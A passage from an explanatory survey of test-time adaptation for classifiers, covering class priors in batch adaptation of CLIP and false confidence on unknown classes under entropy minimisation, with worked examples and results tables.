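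TransCLIP also estimates how much pictures of a class vary in each feature and pulls each picture's probabilities towards those of its three nearest neighbours. On the 11 datasets of the base-to-new test, using each whole test set as one batch, it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 65.3% to 70.3%. It took about 14 seconds per dataset, while a method that tuned prompts on the same unlabelled pictures took over two and a half hours and reached 69.8%.

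The text still matters after the clusters have formed. When Zanella and colleagues reduced the weight of the original prediction to a tenth, TransCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.3% to 56.3%, below CLIP's 66.6%. The change made almost no difference on satellite pictures, which had only 10 classes.

### Where the class prior enters

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture shows class $c$ is proportional to $\pi_c\,p(f_i|c)$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the batch and $p(f_i|c)$ is how likely the picture's features $f_i$ are for that class. Including the shares in the third step would add $\ln \pi_c$ to the score of each class, like a separate offset for each class.

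Zhou and Wang's formula has no such term, so it in effect assumes that all classes are equally common, as does TransCLIP. This does little harm when a batch is a whole test set with similar numbers of pictures per class, but it is less safe for a wildlife camera, which may record only a few of the species on its list.

Suppose a batch of 100 pictures shows 20 each of horses, cows, sheep, dogs and cats, but the list of possible answers also includes 95 other animals. A method that forced all 100 classes to have the same number of pictures would assign one picture to each, so at most 5 of its 100 answers could be right.

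Real methods are less strict, but they produce the same kind of error. Donkeys are on the list but not in the batch, and CLIP gives each horse picture a small probability of showing a donkey. The second step averages the pictures using these probabilities as weights, then rescales the average to length 1, so a small total weight has no effect. The donkey centre therefore moves away from the donkey text to the horses that look most like donkeys. TransCLIP has a similar problem from the start, because it places each class's first centre at the average of the eight pictures with the most confident predictions for that class, even if none of them shows it.

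Suppose eight of the horses look a little like donkeys. The text gives odds of 3 to 1 for "horse", but these pictures are so close to the misplaced donkey centre that the clusters give odds of 5 to 1 for "donkey". Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 3 for "donkey", so all eight get the wrong label. If eight pictures of each of the other four animals were also mislabelled as a lookalike, accuracy would be at most 60%.

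Even rough estimates of the class shares would prevent this. Estimates of 20% for horses and 1% for donkeys would multiply the odds of "horse" by 20, to 12 to 1 in its favour.

### StatA: anchoring the clusters to the text

Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, tested several batch methods on batches with only some of the classes. They also proposed a method, StatA, that keeps a class's centre near its text unless enough pictures support moving it:

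$$\mu_c = w_c v_c + (1-w_c)\,t_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c+\alpha}.$$

Here $v_c$ is the weighted average of the pictures, as before, $n_c$ is the number of pictures whose top class is currently $c$, and $\alpha$ is 1. If a class has no pictures, its centre stays at its text. With one picture, the centre moves halfway to that picture's features, and with 20 pictures it moves 95% of the way to their average. In the example, the donkey centre would stay at the donkey text as long as no picture had "donkey" as its top class.

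These are average accuracies on the 11 datasets. Datasets with fewer classes than the stated range use as many as they have.

| Method | 64 pictures, 1–4 classes | 64 pictures, 5–25 classes | 1,000 pictures, 25–50 classes | Whole dataset, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Dirichlet | 68.5 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 29.5 |
| ZLaP | 27.5 | 44.7 | 52.2 | 66.4 |
| TransCLIP | 38.9 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 70.3 |
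| StatA | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.8 | 69.9 |

TransCLIP has the highest accuracy when all classes are present, but its accuracy is 26 points lower than CLIP's when only one to four are. ZLaP, which spreads labels through a graph of similar pictures, follows the same pattern. Dirichlet penalises using many classes, so it does well when few are present but very badly when all of them are. On 397 kinds of scene, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 62.5% for CLIP.

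StatA works without being given the number of classes in a batch, and it outperformed CLIP on average in all of these tests. When all classes are present, it scores only 0.4 points lower than TransCLIP.

### MOON: a separate anchor strength for each class

StatA pulls every class towards its text with the same strength. If two horses do get the label "donkey", the donkey centre moves two thirds of the way towards them. MOON, from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*, uses CLIP's original predictions to estimate which classes are present, and holds the others more firmly in place. It replaces $\alpha$ with

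$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{average}_i\, z^0_{ic} \times \max_i z^0_{ic}}}.$$

Suppose CLIP's probability for "horse" averages 0.20 over the batch and reaches 0.95 for one picture. Then $\alpha_c$ is 2.3, and 20 pictures move the centre 90% of the way. If the probability for "donkey" averages 0.01 and never exceeds 0.30, $\alpha_c$ is 18, and two pictures move the centre only 10% of the way. MOON includes the maximum because a class that is present but rare has a low average but may have a high probability for one picture.

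MOON also gives less weight to pictures with uncertain predictions and models each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a version of the bell curve for directions. The table compares it with StatA and five earlier batch methods: Dirichlet, ZLaP, TransCLIP, GDA-CLIP and ADAPT. CLIP on its own scores 65.2 throughout.

| Pictures in batch | Classes present | Earlier methods below CLIP | StatA | MOON |
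|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1–4 | 4 of 5 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| 64 | 2–10 | 4 of 5 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| 64 | 5–25 | 3 of 5 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| 1,000 | 5–25 | 5 of 5 | 69.7 | 72.9 |
| 1,000 | 25–50 | 5 of 5 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| 1,000 | 50–100 | 4 of 5 | 69.0 | 69.2 |

MOON's lead is largest when few classes are present. On ImageNet, with batches of 64 pictures from 2 to 10 classes, it raised accuracy from 66.6% to 83.8%. A gain that large is possible because, once the absent classes are ruled out, the classifier only has to tell apart at most ten classes, which is much easier than telling apart 1,000.

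Most of the improvement comes from the class-specific anchors. Without them, MOON's average accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.0% on batches of 64. Removing the weights for uncertain pictures lowered it by 0.1 points on batches of 64 and 0.7 points on batches of 1,000. The choice of distribution matters mainly for speed, since a version of MOON with ordinary bell curves was less than one point worse.

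MOON loses its lead when the mix of classes is close to even. Huang and colleagues also tested streams of pictures that arrive 128 at a time, varying how strongly pictures of the same class cluster in time. When the classes were well mixed, MOON reached 66.5%, StatA 67.0%, and TDA, which keeps a memory of earlier pictures, 67.7%. MTA, which only compares altered versions of a single picture, reached 66.6%. When the classes arrived one after another, MOON reached 73.9%, StatA 69.1% and TDA 66.6%. Huang and colleagues explain that MOON's anchors favour batches with few classes, so MOON still has a built-in, though milder, assumption about the class mix.

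The losses are larger on some datasets. The satellite dataset has only 10 classes, so a batch with "5–25 classes" contains at least half of them. With 64 pictures, TransCLIP raised accuracy on this dataset from 48.3% to 58.2%, while StatA lowered it to 45.0% and MOON to 42.9%. CLIP's text features represent satellite pictures poorly, and anchoring the clusters to them keeps the clusters in the wrong place.

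### Why audio suffers less

Zhou and Wang tested their simplified method on CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound. On a set of 50 everyday sounds, such as a barking dog, they drew batches of 200 clips with increasingly uneven class shares:

| Most common to least common class | CLAP alone | With clustering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 89.5 | 94.5 | 4.9 |
| 5:1 | 89.6 | 93.1 | 3.5 |
| 20:1 | 89.4 | 92.5 | 3.1 |

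Like TransCLIP, the method assumes that all classes are equally common, but it still helped when the imbalance was 20:1. The rarer half of the classes gained 4.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the more common half.

One reason is that this test is much easier. A 20:1 ratio makes some classes rare but leaves most in the batch, and Zhou and Wang note that one or two clips are enough to move a centre in the right direction. When a batch contains only 5 to 25 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, over 97% of the classes have no pictures in it. The audio batches were also less uneven than the ratio suggests. To reach 20:1 with 200 clips, the most common class would need about 12 clips, but each batch came from a group of 400 clips with only 8 per class.

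Clustering helped when a batch had at least about 2.5 clips per possible class, and made results worse below about 1.5. The uneven batches averaged 4 clips per class, while a batch of 64 ImageNet pictures averages 0.06 pictures per class.

However, this rule alone can't explain TransCLIP's failures. The flower dataset has 102 classes, so a batch of 1,000 pictures averages almost 10 per class. With 50 to 100 classes present, TransCLIP raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.3%, but with 5 to 25 present it lowered accuracy to 58.7%. Both tests used the same batch size and list of answers, so the absent classes must have caused the difference.

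CLAP's high starting accuracy probably helps too, because most clips begin in the right cluster. Stopping after three rounds probably also helps. On batches of 64 clips, accuracy fell with every round, from 90.2% after the first to 88.7% after the third, because the centres moved towards clips with wrong labels. A fairer comparison with pictures would use audio batches in which most of the 50 sounds are absent.

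Clustering also helps little when the original predictions are barely better than guessing. CLAP correctly classified 11.7% of recordings of places such as parks and airports, where guessing would get 10%, and clustering raised this only to 13.1%.

### A disliked name or a rare class

A method can estimate the class shares from the predictions instead of assuming they are equal. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) treats the problem as label shift. It keeps CLIP fixed, estimates how common each class is as pictures arrive in a stream, and reweights the predictions accordingly.

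However, CLIP also favours some class names over others. Suppose a batch shows two models of aircraft, and CLIP's probabilities average 80% for the first and 20% for the second. The second model may really be rare, or the two may be equally common and CLIP may give the second too little probability because its name leaves out the manufacturer. If the second model is rare, its scores should stay low, but if its name is the problem, they should be raised. Either correction adds a constant to the class's logit, so the average predictions aren't enough to tell which one is right.

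Choosing wrongly makes the bias worse. If the two models are equally common, treating 80% and 20% as their true shares divides the second model's odds by four. If CLIP had given the correct label a 60% probability for a picture of the second model, that probability would fall to 27% and the picture would get the wrong label.

MOON faces the same ambiguity, because CLIP gives low probabilities both to an absent class and to a present class whose name it matches poorly to the pictures. MOON keeps the class's centre near the text in both cases, which may explain its result on aircraft pictures when a batch of 1,000 contained at least half of the 100 aircraft models. MOON scored 23.4% and StatA 23.9%, both below CLIP's 24.7%, while TransCLIP, ZLaP, GDA-CLIP and ADAPT scored 25.4% to 26.3%. The differences are small, but MOON and StatA rely most on the text, and the only other method that scored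 below CLIP was Dirichlet.

### Letting the pictures choose the prior

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach*, use the pictures to decide between the two explanations. Their system, PACIL, learns new groups of classes one after another, each from class names and unlabelled pictures. It trains a classifier with CLIP's probabilities as labels, so a wrong class prior in those probabilities would carry over into the classifier.

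For each group of classes, PACIL chooses a prior as follows:

1. It averages CLIP's probabilities over the pictures to get the predicted class shares $\bar p$.
2. It makes a balanced version of the predictions by adding a constant to each class's logit until every class has the same total probability.
3. It clusters the pictures, starting from the balanced version, and averages the results to get new class shares $\bar q$.
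4. It calculates how much of the original imbalance has come back. With $u$ for equal shares, this is

$$\rho = \frac{(\bar q-u)^\top(\bar p-u)}{\lVert \bar p-u\rVert^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is above one half, meaning $\bar q$ is closer to CLIP's original shares than to equal ones, PACIL keeps the original predictions. Otherwise it uses the balanced version. The reasoning is that the balanced version has no imbalance of its own, so any imbalance that reappears must come from how the pictures group together.

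In the aircraft example, the original shares are 80% and 20%. If clustering gives 75% and 25%, $\rho$ is 0.83, and PACIL treats the second model as rare. If it gives 55% and 45%, $\rho$ is 0.17, and PACIL attributes the second model's low original share to CLIP's bias against its name.

Tang and colleagues compared the rule with always using the same version. Always keeping CLIP's original shares lowered average accuracy by 5.3 points on aircraft, where the classes are equally common, and always balancing the shares lowered it by 4.1 points on scenes, where the classes differ in size. The rule matched the better choice on both datasets. On videos of human actions, it chose different versions for different groups of classes and scored 0.2 points higher than either fixed choice. The rule therefore helps mainly by avoiding a bad choice when nobody knows which kind of dataset they have.

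The rule still applies one explanation to a whole group of classes, although a group can contain both rare classes and classes whose names the classifier disfavours. It also depends on pictures of the same class forming clear clusters. PACIL's weakest results were on ObjectNet, a dataset of objects in unusual positions and settings, where pictures of the same class often don't cluster clearly.

PACIL is also designed for groups that contain pictures of every named class. If only 5 of 100 classes were present, the balanced version would still give each absent class a hundredth of the total probability, as in the animal example, and the rule would depend on the clustering to correct this.

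## Inputs from unknown classes: false confidence and entropy minimisation at test time

Batch methods such as MOON assume that every picture shows a class on the list of possible answers. But a wildlife camera can also photograph an animal from an unknown class, and an ordinary classifier then labels it as a familiar class, often with high confidence. Test-time adaptation, which changes a model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, can make this false confidence worse.

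### Why softmax has to give a familiar answer

Suppose a classifier trained only on horses and tigers is given a picture of a zebra. Softmax makes the two probabilities sum to one, so one of them must be at least 50%. Its confidence depends on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0.8 in favour of horse gives 69%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Training widens the gap on pictures of horses and tigers but includes no zebras, so nothing keeps the gap small on pictures of zebras.

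Softmax also discards information that could help identify inputs from unknown classes. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 5.8 and 5 give 69% for horse, and so do logits of 0.8 and 0. The lower pair may mean that the picture matches neither class well, but the probabilities don't show it.

### ReLU networks far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in one setting false confidence is almost unavoidable. A ReLU network uses a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its input space divides into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof has three steps:

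1. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually stays in a single region.
2. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ eventually leads, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
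3. Softmax turns an ever-growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose the logits in the last region are $0.3\alpha + 1$ for horse and $0.1\alpha + 2$ for tiger. At $\alpha = 5$ they are equal. At $\alpha = 30$ they are 10 and 5, and the network classifies the input as a horse with 99.3% confidence. At a higher temperature, $\alpha$ only has to be larger to reach the same confidence. The theorem holds for almost every starting point, provided no two classes have identical $v_k$ in the region.

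Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then moved the pixels back into the valid range. Each of the four networks they tested was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images.

They also measured the average top probability of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The last column gives the results for a network also trained to give all ten classes equal probability on noise, including the nearby noise images on which it was most confident.

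| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 26.3 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |

The extra training reduced false confidence on noise and images of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-100 or images of classrooms. Lowering a network's confidence on meaningless images doesn't lower its confidence on ordinary pictures of unknown classes.

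### Predictions that drift towards a constant

In the table, the ordinary network is too confident about unfamiliar pictures, but less confident than about familiar ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern across eight datasets of pictures and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards the best single answer a network could give for every input. For a classifier, this answer is the share of each class in the training data. If 60% of the training pictures showed horses and the rest showed tigers, the answer would be 60% horse and 40% tiger.

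In their explanation, the weights in later layers respond mainly to the kinds of features that training inputs produce. Shifted inputs produce features that fit these weights less well, so the features' length, or *norm*, shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the network's constants, such as the numbers each layer adds regardless of the input, so it is close to the constant answer.

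This doesn't contradict the theorem. Hein and colleagues multiply the input without limit, which makes the features longer, while Kang and colleagues study inputs such as rotated digits and sketches, whose features tend to get shorter. The drift has exceptions, including pictures altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues also tested known classes under shift, so their experiments are weaker evidence about pictures of unknown classes. The drift may also stop early. On house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network was 80% confident on average, whereas its constant answer gives each class 10%.

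Even a classifier that had drifted all the way to its constant answer would still name a class. If 95% of a camera's training pictures showed deer, it would answer "deer" with 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict rewards of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. On four datasets, this network abstained more often as inputs shifted further from the training data, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

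### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors based on a classifier's outputs respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A classifier trained on horses and tigers has features for manes and claws. A picture of a teapot activates few of these features, so the class scores are low and the detector flags the picture as unfamiliar. The detector doesn't respond to the spout, because the network never learned a feature for spouts.

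If this is right, we would expect a detector to miss an unknown class when the image contains familiar features. A zebra has a horse's body and a tiger's stripes, so it may activate the network's features as strongly as a known animal does. An image of a teapot next to a horse could also pass as familiar.

Later work supports both halves of this prediction. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of new features. Measuring what the familiar features leave unexplained in an input reduced the number of misses. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes new categories for known ones they closely resemble.

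How well a detector finds unknown classes also depends on whether it uses the network's softmax probabilities or its features. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), an electronic nose identifies samples by the gases they give off. The network separated its six known classes almost perfectly, but its softmax probabilities were poor at revealing unknown ones. A detector that measured how far a sample's features were from those of the known classes caught 87% of the unknown samples at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because the same network's features contained information that softmax had mostly lost.

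### Tent: lowering entropy on the test inputs

*Tent*, a method from 2021, adapts a classifier to a new style, such as foggy pictures, without any labels. For each batch $B$ of test inputs, it takes a training step that lowers the average entropy $H$ of the predictions:

$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} H(p(x)).$$

Tent changes only the network's *batch normalisation* layers. These layers rescale each feature to a standard average and spread, then multiply it by one learned number and add another. Tent recomputes the average and spread from the test batch and trains each feature's two learned numbers.

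Entropy minimisation can help when every input belongs to a known class. If fog makes the classifier less certain but most of its top answers are still right, raising its confidence in those answers mostly moves its predictions towards the correct classes. The classifier uses the same parameters for every picture, so a change that corrects for fog in pictures it is fairly sure about can also correct its answers on doubtful ones.

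Much of Tent's benefit can come from recomputing the averages. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, compared recomputing the averages alone with using Tent. They tested on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with noise, blur, weather and other damage, and added pictures of unknown classes damaged in the same ways. Accuracy on known classes was 28.2% without adaptation, 43.6% with new averages alone and 45.8% with Tent.

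### How lower entropy makes an unknown input look familiar

With two classes, the entropy depends only on the gap $d$ between their logits. If $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the probability of the first class, then $dH/dp = \ln((1-p)/p) = -d$ and $dp/dd = p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dH}{dd} = -d\,p(1-p).$$

A step that lowers the entropy therefore raises $d$ when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative, so the leading class gains either way. The formula doesn't include the correct label or account for the possibility that both answers are wrong. With more than two classes, the slopes are the ones given earlier for DCN's entropy term, and the step always raises the leading class's logit the most.

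Take a horse in fog, with a gap of 2 in favour of horse, and a zebra, with a gap of 0.8. If each step changes both logits by the size of their slopes, the probability of horse develops as follows:

| Steps | Horse in fog | Zebra (unknown class) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 69% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 97% | 94% |

At first, a detector that rejects answers below 80% confidence would accept the horse and reject the zebra. After three steps it would accept both. The classifier's confidence on the horse was already close to 100% and could rise only a little, so its confidence on the zebra caught up.

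Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025) observed both effects of Tent in one test in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization*. Their classifier recognised 100 human activities from damaged video and sound, and some clips showed unknown activities. Tent raised accuracy on the known activities from 53.0% to 61.9%. But *separation*, the chance that a random known clip gets a higher confidence than a random unknown one, fell from 64.8% to 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

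### Lowering entropy for some inputs and raising it for others

*Open-set test-time adaptation* aims to keep the gain in accuracy without the loss of separation. Some methods leave suspicious inputs out of the training steps. OSTTA, from 2023, drops an input if adaptation has lowered the model's confidence on it, on the assumption that this happens to inputs from unknown classes. STAMP trains on a memory of test inputs with low entropy and consistent predicted labels.

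UniEnt (2024) also trains on the suspicious inputs. It scores how familiar each input looks and fits two bell curves to the scores, one for known classes and one for unknown classes. It then lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on inputs that probably belong to known classes and raises it on the rest. Some methods covered earlier do something similar during training, but with examples already labelled as known or unknown.

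AEO, the method of Dong and colleagues, replaces the two groups with a weight that changes smoothly. With $H$ scaled to run from 0 to 1, the loss for an input is

$$L = -H \tanh(\beta(H-\alpha)).$$

If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 4$, the factor multiplying $-H$ is −0.92 for an input with an entropy of 0.2, so training lowers its entropy further. At an entropy of 0.9, the factor is 0.83, and training raises the entropy. At an entropy of 0.6, the factor is zero, which is meant to leave doubtful inputs alone. This works only if the training step treats the factor as a fixed number. Otherwise, the slope of the loss at $H = \alpha$ is $-\alpha\beta$, and training would raise the entropy of those inputs.

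AEO also trains the model so that its predictions from video and sound agree on inputs that seem known and disagree on the others. The table shows averages for recognising eight kitchen actions in an unfamiliar kitchen. The last column gives the share of unknown clips that a detector accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known clips.

| Method | Accuracy on known actions | Separation | Unknown clips accepted |
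|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.0 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| Tent | 47.1 | 51.9 | 92.8 |
| OSTTA | 47.8 | 53.3 | 91.2 |
| UniEnt | 49.9 | 78.3 | 66.1 |
| AEO | 50.9 | 85.6 | 48.7 |

Leaving out suspicious inputs hardly helped here, while raising their entropy helped a lot. Most of AEO's gain comes from its main loss, which reached a separation of 84.9% without the comparison of video and sound. However, the unknown clips came from a different dataset, with people, animals and cartoon characters doing other things, so they may have been easy to tell from the known clips by their general look.

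The effects grow with repeated passes over the test data. On that second dataset, with the kitchen clips as unknowns, ten passes raised AEO's separation from 72.5% to 79.6% but lowered its accuracy from 59.5% to 56.8%. Tent's separation fell from 59.8% to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

### ROSETTA: the two aims conflict

Raising entropy for inputs from unknown classes and lowering it for known ones works only as well as the method can tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues tested several familiarity scores on damaged pictures, using the true labels to find the best possible threshold for each. Even the best score put 24% of the pictures in the wrong group on CIFAR-10-C (the damaged version of CIFAR-10), 30% on CIFAR-100-C, 33% on ImageNet-C and 39% on Tiny-ImageNet-C. Training on these groups then makes the classifier less certain about many known pictures and more certain about many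 unknown ones.

They also found that lowering entropy makes the features of all inputs longer. Apart from any constant, the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert \cos\theta_c,$$

where $a$ is the feature vector, $w_c$ is the class's weight vector and $\theta_c$ is the angle between them. The weights $w_c$ stay fixed during adaptation, so the network can become more confident either by turning the features towards a class or simply by making them longer. Doubling the length doubles every logit gap, which would take the zebra from 69% to 83% horse without any better match. Short features are normally a sign of an unfamiliar input, as Kang and colleagues also found, so lengthening them for every input is unhelpful.

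Their method, ROSETTA, still lowers the entropy of inputs that seem known, but it no longer raises the entropy of the others. Two new terms replace that step:

$$L_{ang} = \text{average}_{known}\left[1-\cos(a,\mu_{\hat y})\right], \qquad L_{norm} = \text{average}_{unknown}\Big[\sum_j |a_j|\Big].$$

The first turns the features of an apparently known input towards $\mu_{\hat y}$, a running average of the features of its predicted class. The second shortens the features of apparently unknown inputs. Wrongly grouping an input should then do less damage. If a foggy horse ends up in the unknown group, shorter features lower its confidence, but "horse" remains the top answer as long as their direction stays about the same. Raising the entropy directly lowers the horse logit relative to the others.

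These are some of the results, with Tent as the basis for the last two methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy | Separation | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy | Separation | ImageNet-C: accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7 | 77.9 | 53.3 | 60.6 | 28.2 | 49.6 |
| New averages only | 84.2 | 80.4 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 43.6 | 55.9 |
| Tent | 79.4 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 65.0 | 45.8 | 51.3 |
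| UniEnt | 84.3 | 92.3 | 59.1 | 89.3 | 47.5 | 56.3 |
| ROSETTA | 84.3 | 93.8 | 59.4 | 91.5 | 48.0 | 57.4 |

ROSETTA improves slightly on UniEnt, but neither separates inputs from known and unknown classes well on ImageNet-C. When Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to the terms for unknown inputs, UniEnt's accuracy on known classes fell, while ROSETTA's held steady.

The conflict is weaker in ROSETTA but remains. On CIFAR-10-C, adding $L_{norm}$ raised separation from 85.6% to 93.8% but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. The result also depends on the base method. With OSTTA as the base, ROSETTA had lower separation on CIFAR-10-C than UniEnt+, a weighted version of UniEnt (96.1% vs. 97.4%), but higher accuracy (85.6% vs. 84.3%).

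### Prototypes and a better split

A later method, UAPA (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*), goes back to raising entropy and tries to improve the split instead. It combines two scores. One measures how closely the direction of a picture's features matches that of the nearest class's weights. This score comes from a frozen copy of the original network, so adaptation can't distort it.

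The other score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For $C$ classes with logits $z_c$, it is

$$u = \frac{C}{\sum_c \left(\ln(1+e^{z_c}) + 1\right)},$$

rescaled within each batch. The logits 5.8 and 5 give a $u$ of 0.16, and the logits 0.8 and 0 give 0.52, although softmax gives 69% for both. Hu and colleagues caution that this is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty, because ordinary training never fixes the level of the logits.

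UAPA then lowers the prediction entropy for apparently known inputs and raises it for the others. It also keeps a *prototype* for each class, which is an average feature direction, and updates it every ten batches. Training pulls apparently known inputs towards the prototype of their predicted class and pushes the others away from the nearest prototype.

When built on Tent, UAPA reached a separation of 96.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 93.3% on CIFAR-100-C. In the same comparison, ROSETTA reached 85.1% on CIFAR-10-C, although Zhao and colleagues report 93.8% for it. ROSETTA scored higher when the methods were built on EATA, a variant of Tent that trains only on selected inputs, with 97.5% in its own paper against 92.8% for UAPA. The two papers used different batch sizes, so it is unclear which method is better.

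The new split explains only part of UAPA's results. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with one like UniEnt's, average separation on the two datasets fell from 94.7% to 94.0%. Removing the prototype updates lowered it to 90.2%.

All these figures are for easy unknowns, because the unknown pictures in the CIFAR tests show house numbers. Hu and colleagues also ran a harder test that treated a fifth of the CIFAR classes as unknown. UAPA had the highest separation, at only 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for UniEnt, 62.1% for recomputing the averages alone, and 61.4% for ROSETTA. When unknown classes closely resemble known ones, none of these methods detects them reliably, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict.

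### Test-time prompt tuning

Entropy minimisation can also adapt CLIP to a single picture. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), from 2022, makes 63 randomly cropped copies of the picture and has CLIP classify all 64 versions. It keeps the 10% whose predictions have the lowest entropy, averages their probabilities and takes one training step on the prompt to lower the entropy of that average. CLIP then classifies the picture with the new prompt.

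TPT averages the predictions for the different versions of an image before computing entropy, so confident but conflicting predictions still give high entropy. Minimising it therefore pushes the predictions to agree. On ten datasets, including flowers, cars and satellite pictures, TPT raised CLIP's average accuracy from 63.6% to 65.1%.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, point out that low entropy doesn't mean that an answer is right. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly labels a picture "petunia" with 40% confidence, but after tuning, TPT labels it "garden phlox" with 91% confidence. TPT's entropy minimisation strengthens the answer that leads in the average of the selected crops, which may differ from the leading answer for the whole picture. A crop that removes a telling detail can still get a confident prediction.

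D2TPT keeps a memory of up to three confident test pictures per class and raises the scores of classes whose stored pictures resemble the new one. It also gives more weight to crops that resemble the other crops, and trains the picture and text features to stay consistent with each other. On the ten datasets, it averaged 68.9% accuracy. A version without these three components already reached 67.1%, so much of the gain over TPT comes from other changes, such as class descriptions written by GPT-4.

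D2TPT reduces confident errors by correcting the answers rather than lowering confidence. It labels the petunia correctly with 98% confidence, and it is also more confident than TPT in the other two examples. The evidence on overconfidence is limited to these three pictures, with no measure of calibration across a dataset. Every test picture showed a class on the list. Given a picture of an unknown flower, the method would still lower the entropy over the listed names, and if the prediction became confident enough, it would store the picture in memory as an example of the wrong class.
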